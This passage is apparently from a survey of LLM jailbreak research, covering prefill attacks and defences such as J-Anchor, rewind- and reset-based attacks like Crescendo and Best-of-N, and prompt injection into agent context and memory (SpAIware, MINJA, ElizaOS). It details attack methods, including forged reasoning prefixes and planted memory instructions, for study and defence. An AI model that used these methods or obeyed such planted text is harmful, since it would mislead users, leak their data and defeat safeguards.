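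A prefix written for this model avoided most of that loss. Struppek and colleagues noticed that GPT-OSS usually begins with a brief safety analysis, so they imitated one that rated the request as safe. This one strategy succeeded on 92.2% of requests, produced longer answers than the generic prefixes, and lowered the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points. The similar forged reasoning described earlier worked from inside a user message, but this imitation sits where the model's own reasoning belongs. A similar prefix for the Qwen3-Next reasoning model raised success from about 32% to 54.8%, and cutting the reasoning short after the prefix raised it to 83.8%.

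### Training a model to back out

To deepen shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues proposed training models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In the toy example, this would raise the 10% chance of backing out without affecting the first token.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, pursued the same end by a different route. Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way whether or not someone has tampered with its context. Their most successful version first records which token the original model would choose at the start of its reply, with no prefix present. It then trains the new model to make the same prediction at every position along a harmful prefix. For a prefix of $k$ tokens, the quantity to minimise is

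$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x),\,P_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{1:i})\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two probability distributions differ. If the original model would have opened with a refusal, the new one learns to break into a refusal at any point in the prefix. A small amount of ordinary refusal training keeps the model from drifting towards compliance in both cases.

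Attack success was measured as how often the model complied with requests when a prefix was present, minus how often it complied without one. Training reduced this difference from 52 percentage points to 0 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 to 0 on Gemma 3 27B. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%. The attack test used only 50 request-prefix pairs, so it could have missed a remaining weakness of a few per cent. A score of zero also shows only that the prefix did not increase compliance, since a model that complied equally often without one would score zero too.

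Versions that matched the model's internal states instead of its predictions did not work, and one raised Gemma's rate from 36% to 80%. Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure to the prefix coming after the prompt. The model's internal states over the prompt are therefore identical with and without the prefix, so matching them teaches the model nothing about prefixes. The same ordering also limits Kwon's probe result.

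### Restoring refusal while the model writes

Yang and colleagues' defence, J-Anchor, corrects the model's internal state as it runs, without changing its parameters. It reads that state at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the attacker's text begins. It measures how strongly the state indicates refusal and how strongly it indicates a harmful request, both relative to 500 harmless prompts. If neither signal is high enough, J-Anchor makes no correction.

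Otherwise it sets a target for each of several internal directions associated with refusal. For direction $i$, with refusal score $z_{R,i}$ and harmfulness score $z_H$ at the marker, the target is

$$z_i^{\star}=\rho\,\max(z_{R,i},z_H),$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction. Whenever the refusal score falls below the target during the prefix, J-Anchor adds enough of that direction to close the gap, and it keeps watch while the model writes the rest. The harmfulness signal can therefore hold refusal up even if the refusal signal was weak to begin with.

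The table shows the results on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The last two columns give the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model refused without any prefix.

| Model | Short prefix, no defence | Short prefix, J-Anchor | 500-token prefix, no defence | 500-token prefix, J-Anchor | Harmless refused, no defence | Harmless refused, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
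| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

It is less certain that the corrections stop the attack by restoring refusal specifically. When Yang and colleagues applied the same corrections along random directions, the attack's success rate on Gemma fell to 0.3%, almost as low as with the real corrections. On the other three models, 34% to 50% of short-prefix attacks still succeeded with random corrections, so the choice of direction clearly mattered there. Similarly, Kwon found that overwriting the internal state at the start of the reply restored refusal every time, even when the replacement state came from a harmless prompt. Almost any disturbance to the model can sometimes stop the attack.

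The closest rival, Any-Depth Alignment, directly exploits shallow refusal. Every 25 tokens, it re-inserts the marker that opens an assistant turn, which puts the model back at the point where it is most likely to refuse. It then checks for signs of refusal, by looking for refusal words in one version and using a trained probe in another. The probe version matched or beat J-Anchor on attack success rate on Llama and Qwen3 8B but did worse on Gemma.

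Which defence refuses fewer harmless requests depends on the judge. With the first automated judge, the probe version of Any-Depth Alignment refused 60.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests on Gemma, against 16.0% for J-Anchor. With a second judge, the figures were 12.8% and 15.6%. Changing the judge also reversed the order on both Qwen models. J-Anchor's advantage in mathematics seems somewhat more reliable. On Qwen3.5 4B, accuracy on 100 MATH-500 problems fell from 92% to 90% with J-Anchor and to 80% with the probe.

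Yang and colleagues did not include Qi and colleagues' recovery training or consistency training in this comparison, so the figures can't show whether it is better to retrain a model or correct it as it runs.

### Attackers who adapt

Neither consistency training nor J-Anchor has been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence and designed prefixes to beat it. Gautam and colleagues tested new requests but used a fixed set of prefixes. Yang and colleagues tested 500-token prefixes that were stronger than the short ones, but another model wrote them in advance without reference to J-Anchor.

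The GPT-OSS results show how much this omission could matter. The model's reasoning protected it on three-quarters of the requests when 115 generic prefixes were tried, but a single prefix imitating its own safety analysis succeeded on 92.2%. Struppek and colleagues say they did little prompt engineering to find that prefix. A low success rate with generic prefixes may therefore reflect weak prefixes more than a robust model.

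J-Anchor turns on or off based on the prompt alone, so an attacker who disguised the request well enough might keep it off and then use an ordinary prefix. Kwon's harm probe, which reads the internal state differently, scored 0.97 on harmful requests phrased like its training examples but only 0.49 on unsafe requests phrased differently. Nobody has tested J-Anchor against a disguised request combined with a prefix. Struppek and colleagues also leave for later work the insertion of a second prefix after the model has begun to refuse, which an attacker who controls the reply can do as often as they like.

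### When the attacker runs the model

An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware also controls the software around it, so they can leave out defenses implemented there, such as J-Anchor, Any-Depth Alignment, and filters on inputs and outputs. Recovery training and consistency training change the model's weights, so their effects remain in the downloaded copy, at least until someone alters it.

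Altering the model is not hard. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, and people publish abliterated models. Struppek and colleagues ran abliterated versions of three models on the same harmful requests with no prefix, five times each. The success rates were 78.2% for the Qwen3-Next reasoning model, 91.6% for its non-reasoning counterpart and 98.3% for GPT-OSS 120B, roughly what an attacker gets by trying all 115 prefixes. Even with a perfect defence against prefilling, this attacker could therefore use an abliterated model instead.

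The two methods did differ in the quality of the harmful answers they produced. When another model compared the best answers from each, it chose the prefilled ones 86.9% of the time for GPT-OSS, but the abliterated ones 85.8% and 92.2% of the time for the two Qwen models. An attacker who could no longer use prefills would therefore lose some answer quality on GPT-OSS and very little on Qwen.

The defences are more useful where a company hosts an open model and lets customers prefill replies, as several API providers do. The customer controls the start of the reply but not the software, so the host can run J-Anchor or serve a retrained model. The host can also screen the request before the model answers. Kwon notes that a prefill cannot affect this filter, since it leaves the prompt unchanged, although a disguised request might still get through.

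## What does an attacker gain from resetting or rewinding a conversation?

Resetting or rewinding a conversation removes every trace of a refused request from the model's context, while the attacker still knows what failed and can try something else. Resets and rewinds only remove text, unlike forged turns and prefills, which add it, and ordinary users can often reset and rewind their conversations.

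A reset throws away any progress, while a rewind keeps the turns that went well. An attacker can also take an opening that worked on one model and replay it on another. The few experiments that restrict these powers suggest that their value varies a lot across attacks and tasks.

### Crescendo, an attack that rewinds

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, a jailbreak built from ordinary-looking questions. The attacker starts with a harmless question about the topic, then repeatedly picks up something in the model's last answer and asks for a little more. This way, the attacker hardly has to mention the harmful goal.

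They tried a mild version on Llama 2 70B using three prompts. The first asked for a history of swearing, the second for the history of one swear word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". After the first two prompts, the model had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to the third. Without the first prompt, the chance was 17.3%, and when the last prompt named the word instead of saying "it", the chance fell below 1%. They tested only one example and inferred these chances from the probability of the reply's first word.

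An automated version, Crescendomation, uses GPT-4 to write the questions. A second GPT-4 prompt checks whether the target refused or a filter was triggered. In either case, the program deletes the question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's record, marked as refused, and GPT-4 writes a different one. Each conversation has at most ten rounds and ten deletions. The program also runs each task ten times from an empty chat, so its results reflect resets as well as rewinds.

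An attacker can rewind a conversation without an API key. When Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo by hand, they used the edit buttons in ChatGPT and Gemini to replace refused questions, and started a new chat in products without an edit button. Products that store the history themselves otherwise let users only add to it. An edit button lets users replace one of their own earlier messages and drop what followed, but they still can't change the assistant's words.

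Other multi-turn attacks never rewind. In GOAT, an attacking model chooses from seven techniques at each turn and continues the same conversation, which still contains any refusals. *SEMA* (2026) trains a model to write the whole series of questions in advance, without seeing any of the target's replies. An attacker can use either method on a product that accepts only new messages.

### What a rewind is worth in a simple model

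Suppose an attack has five steps and the model accepts each with probability 0.7. If a refusal ends the attempt, one conversation succeeds with probability

$$0.7^5\approx 0.168.$$

An attacker who can reset ten times gets eleven fresh conversations. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.168)^{11}\approx 0.87.$$

An attacker who can rewind ten times stays in one conversation and repeats only the refused step. This attacker succeeds if the fifth acceptance comes after no more than ten refusals. If there are $r$ refusals, they can fall anywhere among the first $4+r$ messages, because the last message must be an acceptance. The chance of success is therefore

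$$\sum_{r=0}^{10}\binom{4+r}{r}\,0.7^5\,0.3^r\approx 0.999.$$

Ten resets raise the success rate from 17% to 87%, and ten rewinds raise it to 99.9%. Rewinding also takes fewer messages. After a refusal at the fifth step, a rewinding attacker retries only that step, while a restarting attacker has to repeat the first four as well. Ten rewinds take at most 15 messages in total, while ten resets mean eleven conversations and could take up to 55. With 15 messages, an attacker who restarts after every refusal would succeed about 60% of the time.

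These figures assume that the model accepts each step with probability 0.7 regardless of what happened before, and that rephrasing a question gives a new, independent chance of acceptance. Real models may refuse the same step more consistently. If the model always accepted 70% of possible steps and never accepted the other 30%, resets and rewinds would not help an attacker who needed the same five steps each time, and the success rate would stay at 17%.

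The advantage of rewinding over carrying on depends on how much a refusal left in the transcript would influence the model's later answers. Under the same assumptions, an append-only attacker with 15 messages would also succeed 99.9% of the time if refusals had no effect. If the first refusal instead halved the chance of acceptance for the rest of the conversation, to 0.35, that attacker would succeed about 79% of the time. Anil and colleagues measured this influence only in transcripts where harmful answers greatly outnumbered refusals.

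### Experiments that restrict rewinding

Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendomation against GPT-4 on 15 tasks with limits of zero, five and ten rewinds. The effect of rewinding depended on the task. Without rewinds, the attack still produced a misleading political blog post every time, but a white nationalist manifesto was difficult to obtain. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 made up for some, but not all, of the loss from removing rewinds.

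This is close to a direct test of the power to rewind. In the published algorithm, a deleted question still uses up one of the ten rounds, so a higher rewind limit doesn't give the attacker more messages. It only affects whether the target can still see its refusals. The same ten-round cap would reduce the 99.9% in the simple model to about 95%, since the attacker would have ten messages instead of 15. The experiment covers only a small set of tasks and one model, which is now several generations old.

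Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested newer models but changed several things at once. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, with a large budget and a small one. With the large budget, each attack used its original settings and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. The small budget allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Because some of the attacks came with lenient judges, they also rescored the large-budget results with three automated judges and counted a success only when all three agreed. The table gives the results on GPT-5.

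| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | All three judges, large budget | All three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack, which can backtrack repeatedly when a conversation stalls, lost almost half its success rate under both scoring methods. ActorBreaker, which can switch to a different line of questioning, lost more than half. X-Teaming, which normally restarts with new strategies, lost about a third under the stricter scoring. Crescendo barely changed, probably because the small budget still let it retry a refused turn up to three times. A few rewinds may give Crescendo most of the benefit of rewinding,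 but no condition removed rewinding altogether, so this is untested.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped individual parts between attacks. The method of writing questions mattered most, while the rules for retrying, restarting and stopping had a moderate effect. An attacker who writes poor questions gains less from being able to delete them.

Results for defences can depend on rewinding too. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested circuit breakers, a form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. Automated Crescendo attacks were scored as successful 54.2% of the time, whereas an earlier study found an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. Each Crescendo run could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks, which delete refusals from the conversation. The comparison therefore can't separate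 the effect of escalating gradually from the effect of deleting refusals. The automated scorer also sometimes counted responses that didn't meet the study's definition of success.

### Many fresh starts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that uses only resets. The attacker sends the same harmful request many times, randomly changing characters in the text each time, and stops at the first harmful answer. Each try is a separate conversation, so the attacker doesn't need to build up a dialogue. The attack also requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

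If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the share of requests that survived $k$ tries would be $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks very quickly. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found a much slower trend. With $N$ tries, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is close to 1, the left-hand side is approximately the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. That share falls as a power of $N$, and each further gain takes many more tries than the last.

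Differences between requests are enough to produce such a curve. Suppose some requests almost always succeed and others almost never do, with $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share that survives $k$ independent tries is then

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The average chance of success on a single try is 50%. After nine tries, 10% of the requests are still unbroken, but only 0.2% would be if every request had a 50% chance on each try. The difference arises because the easy requests are broken early, and further tries are least likely to work on those that remain. Whenever requests differ in difficulty and the tries on each are independent, applying the average chance to every request overstates how often repeated tries succeed.

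*Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers already knew that averaging unequal success rates can create power laws, but it disputes that Best-of-N follows a clean one. Earlier work reported that success speeds up after enough tries, and the paper finds that the limited size of the test sets could explain this. A finite set has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the usual formula applies to it.

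The same effect appears in Russinovich and colleagues' comparison of Crescendo with other attacks. They ran each attack ten times on 50 harmful requests to GPT-4. The third column shows what the formula would give if every request were equally hard.

| Attack | Average success per run | Formula for ten runs | Requests broken within ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | over 99.9% | 98% |
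| PAIR | 40.0% | 99.4% | 76% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 99.0% | 86% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 98.8% | 82% |

PAIR, which keeps revising a single prompt, has the second-highest average but succeeds on the fewest requests within ten runs, because its successes are concentrated on a smaller set of requests. An attacker with only one try might therefore choose PAIR over many-shot jailbreaking, but would do better with many-shot jailbreaking if they had ten.

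Repetition also helps only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation has to come from the attack, which may change its wording at random, or from randomness in the target or its defences. Without either, a hundred attempts are no better than one. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses as a share of all attempts. In its main experiments, this share was between 0.97 and 1.00.

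It also estimates success within $N$ tries without assuming that all requests are equally hard. If a tester stores $M$ responses to one request and $s$ of them are harmful, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one harmful response is

$$1-\binom{M-s}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

For each request, the tester calculates the chance that a random sample of responses includes at least one harmful one, then averages those chances across requests. For example, if 4 of 100 responses are harmful, ten of them chosen at random will include at least one harmful response about 35% of the time.

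The formula also doesn't fit an attacker who learns between resets, but for the opposite reason. PAIR bases later prompts on feedback from earlier ones, so the chance of success may rise from one fresh conversation to the next. A formula based on the first attempt would then understate what the attacker can achieve.

### Repeated attempts against agents

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), reports an early test of repeated attacks on agents. The test used injection attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five malicious tasks ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25 attempts.

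Providers now report similar results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The table compares CAISI's result and two results for Claude Opus 4.5 with the rate the formula would give.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
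| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |

For the Opus 4.5 figures in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. The single-attempt rate of 4.7% would also have been a poor guide, since it is far below the eventual 63%.

The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% in a graphical interface. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

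Newer Claude models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, and no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On the same 15-attempt measure, Schneier on Security lists 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

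Most of these figures come from Anthropic because few competitors publish comparable ones. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported attack success over repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how attack success grew with more attempts.

Even a long run of failed attacks is evidence only about the kind of attack people tried. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts, and warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would put the chance per attempt below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but that limit would not apply to a better attack. When CAISI's red team designed new attacks for Claude 3.5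 Sonnet, the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 11% to 81%, a much larger increase than the team found from 25 repetitions in its other test.

### Replaying an opening on another model

An attacker who has found a successful conversation may not need to search again. Russinovich and colleagues took the questions from Crescendo conversations that had worked on other models and put them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. On both models, this succeeded at least 90% of the time for the political blog post but almost never for the manifesto or a sexually explicit scene. Attacks tailored to the target worked better overall, partly because some of the replayed questions referred to answers that the new model hadn't given.

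In that experiment, the target still wrote all its own replies, so the attacker only had to send messages. *Precomputing Turns for Attacks*, which covers Microsoft's red-teaming software PyRIT, instead shows how to save the opening of a conversation with one model, including that model's answers, and continue it with another. The example creates the opening with a less restricted version of GPT-4o and continues the attack on a DeepSeek model. This saves time because slow multi-turn attacks can start near the end.

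For the DeepSeek model, though, the saved answers are forged turns. It receives a record in which the assistant has already cooperated, and it never had a chance to refuse the earlier questions. According to PyRIT, the method works on any target whose prompt history the tester can modify. The method therefore doesn't show whether someone who can only send messages could have brought the model to the same point.

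*SEMA* doesn't need such access. Its prepared questions work across different target models without relying on particular replies, and its success rate grows with the number of attempts. An attacker could replay the questions in new conversations on a product that stores the conversation history on its servers.

### The settings in red-team tools

Several widely available testing tools can rewind a conversation, usually up to a limit that the tester can change. PyRIT's *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)* gives an example with up to seven turns and four backtracks. *Attack strategies*, in the documentation for Strands Agents, a kit for building and testing agents, lists defaults of ten of each. The kit's version of PAIR returns the target to its starting state before every new attempt, and its version of GOAT only adds messages.

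Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* describes an automated attacker, Hydra, that can backtrack only when it supplies the conversation history itself. Hydra normally sends the whole transcript with each message and can backtrack up to ten times. If the tester marks the target as stateful, meaning that the target keeps its own history, Hydra sends only the newest message and cannot backtrack. It can still record which tactics worked and reuse them in later tests.

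The stateful setting suits a product that doesn't let users rewind a conversation. If a chat product has an edit button, this setting could underestimate the attacker, who can rewind without access to the stored transcript. The default could overestimate the attacker when users can't edit or branch a conversation. A tester has to check what the product's interface allows as well as where the history is stored.

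### What a rewind leaves in place

Rewinding a conversation changes what the model receives next, but it doesn't undo the model's earlier actions. Suppose an attacker persuades a customer service agent to issue a refund and then rewinds to the message before it. The refund has still been paid, but the agent's transcript no longer mentions it, so the agent may issue it again. Emails, purchases and file deletions also remain in effect after a rewind, unless the tester restores the systems that the agent acted on.

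Strands Agents takes account of this in its version of Crescendo. By default, the attack stops as soon as the target calls a tool, and it never backtracks over a turn that included a tool call. Testers can turn off this default for tools that only look things up, since otherwise a test of an agent that consults a database for every answer would end after one turn. The documentation advises keeping it on for tools that send emails or issue refunds. When it is off, tool calls from deleted turns still stay in the test record, and the final judge examines them.

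Deleted questions can also stay in the provider's logs. When the client holds the history, the provider receives each new branch as another request, and it has already received the refused version. A monitoring system that compares requests from the same account can detect that an attacker has tried ten wordings, even though the model has no access to the earlier attempts. A Best-of-N attack may leave hundreds or thousands of near-identical requests. Opening a new chat won't undo a flag or suspension on the account, although the attacker may have rehearsed on a different account first.

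## How can outsiders insert text into an agent's context or memory?

An outsider can insert text into an agent's context by putting it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a forum comment. If the application saves notes between sessions, the text can carry over into later sessions.

### The path of one planted sentence

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare hotels in Paris. One hotel's page contains a sentence, invisible to people, telling AI assistants to remember the hotel as the user's favourite. The assistant fetches the page and saves the preference in its notes. A month later, it recommends the same chain for a trip to Lyon. The table shows what the hotel controls at each step.

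| Where the sentence is | Content | Position | Role label | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Free choice | Anywhere on the page | None yet | The hotel decides when to publish it |
| Tool result | Whatever the fetching tool keeps | Within the text the tool returns | Tool | The user's request decides when the agent reads it |
| Summary or memory | The model may reword it | The application decides | Saved note or user preference | Usually the same session |
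| Later session | Whatever the note says | The application decides | Saved note or user preference | Whenever the application loads the note |

The hotel loses control over the wording and timing of its sentence, but the sentence gains authority. A careful model may ignore it in the tool result because it comes from a third party, but in the later session it appears among the application's own notes about the user, possibly with no record of its source.

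### From a web page to a tool result

The first step has been called indirect prompt injection since Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it on applications built around language models in *Not what you've signed up for*. In one attack, they placed a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, which led a GPT-4 search application to look up a code word. The search result contained the main instruction, so the attacker needed to add very little to the article. In another attack, they encoded the instruction as a string of letters and digits and had the model decode it, which would defeat a filter that looks for suspicious words.

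Providers now measure how often such attacks work on their products. Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work.

| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

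The safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards lowered the attack success rate by 5.8 percentage points, while adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 11.9. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for a later model, Opus 4.8, where attacks succeeded 31% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them.

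Opus 5, the newer model, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, its true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Real attackers may also use methods the scenarios leave out, such as the imitated user messages that Edelman and colleagues tested.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat reports that the company gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the score is one minus the attack success rate, that rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Because the score covers only known attacks, it gives little indication of how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

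The usual defence at this step is to separate data from instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two versions from Microsoft. Spotlighting isolates untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data, but the model still has to act on the distinction. FIDES uses information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what it can influence. These restrictions can hold even when the text fools the model, but they can also interfere with legitimate work, since users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in an email.

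### From a tool result to a saved memory

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to insert an instruction into ChatGPT's long-term memory. He describes the attack, on the macOS app, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted page or document, text in it made the model call its memory tool and save an instruction, which was then present in every new conversation.

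The saved instruction was for ChatGPT to display an image from Rehberger's server and include the user's data in the image's web address. Each time the app requested the image, the server received the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers. The image could be invisible, so the user might notice nothing. Rehberger had no direct access to the memory store, but he wrote to it by getting the model to use its own tool.

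OpenAI treated the theft of data and the false memories as separate problems. Rehberger reported the image trick in April 2023, and that December OpenAI began checking whether links were safe to display. The check ran in the client and at first protected only the web version, so the iOS app was still vulnerable, and so were the macOS and Android apps released later. In May 2024 he reported that websites could plant false memories, but OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent a demonstration of the full attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

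The fix blocked the images, but Rehberger noted that a website could still make ChatGPT store anything in its memory. Blocking the images protects against data theft even when a malicious instruction is already in memory. It doesn't stop a false memory from distorting ChatGPT's answers, for example by biasing a recommendation.

### Links that write the user's message

Companies have already tried to plant such recommendations. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence what an assistant remembered. Most were instructions to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source, and the most aggressive included whole passages of marketing copy to be saved. The companies, all real businesses and one of them a security vendor, typically hid the prompt behind a button offering an AI summary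 of the page. A free software package supplies the code for such buttons.

The method works because most major assistants allow a web address to fill in the user's message. When someone clicks the button, the assistant receives the company's text under the user's role label, so the request to remember appears to come from the user. The hotel's sentence had to get into memory from a tool result. A link skips that step, so separating tool results from instructions can't stop this method.

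Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft and Rehberger both advise users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This only helps after an entry has been saved, and users may overlook a plausible one. If assistants asked for confirmation before saving each memory, users would catch some of these entries sooner, but those who have just clicked a helpful-looking button may approve the request too.

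### Filling a shared memory with ordinary queries

Some agents store past tasks and use similar ones as examples for new tasks. If all users share the same store, an attacker can add to it by using the agent. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) call their version of this attack MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. It requires no direct write access but assumes a shared memory.

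The agents they attacked store each query $q$ with the reasoning $R_q$ that the agent produced. Before answering a new query, the agent retrieves the $k$ most similar records and places them in its context:

$$(q_1,R_{q_1}),\dots,(q_k,R_{q_k}),\,q.$$

Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return data about patient B. They need the memory to contain records of the form

$$\big(a_v,\,[\,b_{v,t},\,R_{a_t}\,]\big),$$

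where $a_v$ is an ordinary question about A, $b_{v,t}$ is a bridging step claiming that A's data are now stored under B, and $R_{a_t}$ is the reasoning for the same question about B.

The attacker can choose the question but can't write the agent's reasoning, so they have to get the agent to produce it. They first attach the false claim to the question. The agent repeats the claim, looks up patient B and stores the exchange. The attacker then sends the question again with a shorter version of the claim, and the agent fills in the missing part by following its own stored example. After four or five rounds, the question looks ordinary and only the stored reasoning contains the false claim. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves the stored exchange because the questions are similar.

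Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. For each of nine pairs per setting, they measured how many attack queries led the agent to produce the false reasoning and how many later queries from other users the attack misdirected.

| Task and model | False reasoning produced | Later queries misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, wrong patient, GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
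| Hospital records, wrong medication, GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages were 98.2% and 76.8%. Performance on unrelated queries barely changed, except on the multiple-choice questions, where it dropped by 10 points. An operator who watched only overall quality could easily miss the attack.

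But these memories were very small. The hospital agent started with four records and the other two with none. The hospital and shopping agents received the attacker's 15 questions mixed with only 50 from other users. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of other users' questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the wrong-patient task fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, although it stayed above 80% on the medication and shopping tasks. They suggest that questions about different patients are short and similar, so harmless records crowd out the malicious ones. They did not test a memory with thousands of records.

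Giving each user a separate memory removes the shared store that the attack depends on. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could then hijack someone's account, but that is much harder than asking questions.

Dong and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o to review queries. When GPT-4o was told to look specifically for claims that one patient's data were under another's name, it flagged 131 of 135 malicious patient queries but none of the 135 malicious shopping queries. When it was told to look for any potential risk, it flagged 123 of the patient queries and 53 of the shopping queries. The broader instruction also made it flag 34 of 50 harmless patient queries, which would make the hospital agent hard to use.

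### False memories in a trading agent

A shared memory can also carry an attack from one platform to another. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) examines ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. An ElizaOS agent stores its history from all users and platforms in one external database.

In one attack, they put a false record into this database by sending the agent a message on Discord, a chat platform. The message imitated the format of the agent's stored history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When someone later asked the agent on X to transfer cryptocurrency, it retrieved the false record and sent the money to the attacker's wallet. The transfer took place on a test network. The method resembles Wei and colleagues'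 chat history tampering, but this attack affected another user's conversation.

In the second attack, Patlan and colleagues wrote a malicious instruction straight into the database, and the agent again redirected a test payment. The experiment assumes direct write access, which Patlan and colleagues argue attackers could get through badly configured permissions, compromised systems or insiders. They also argue that many ElizaOS bots use online storage.

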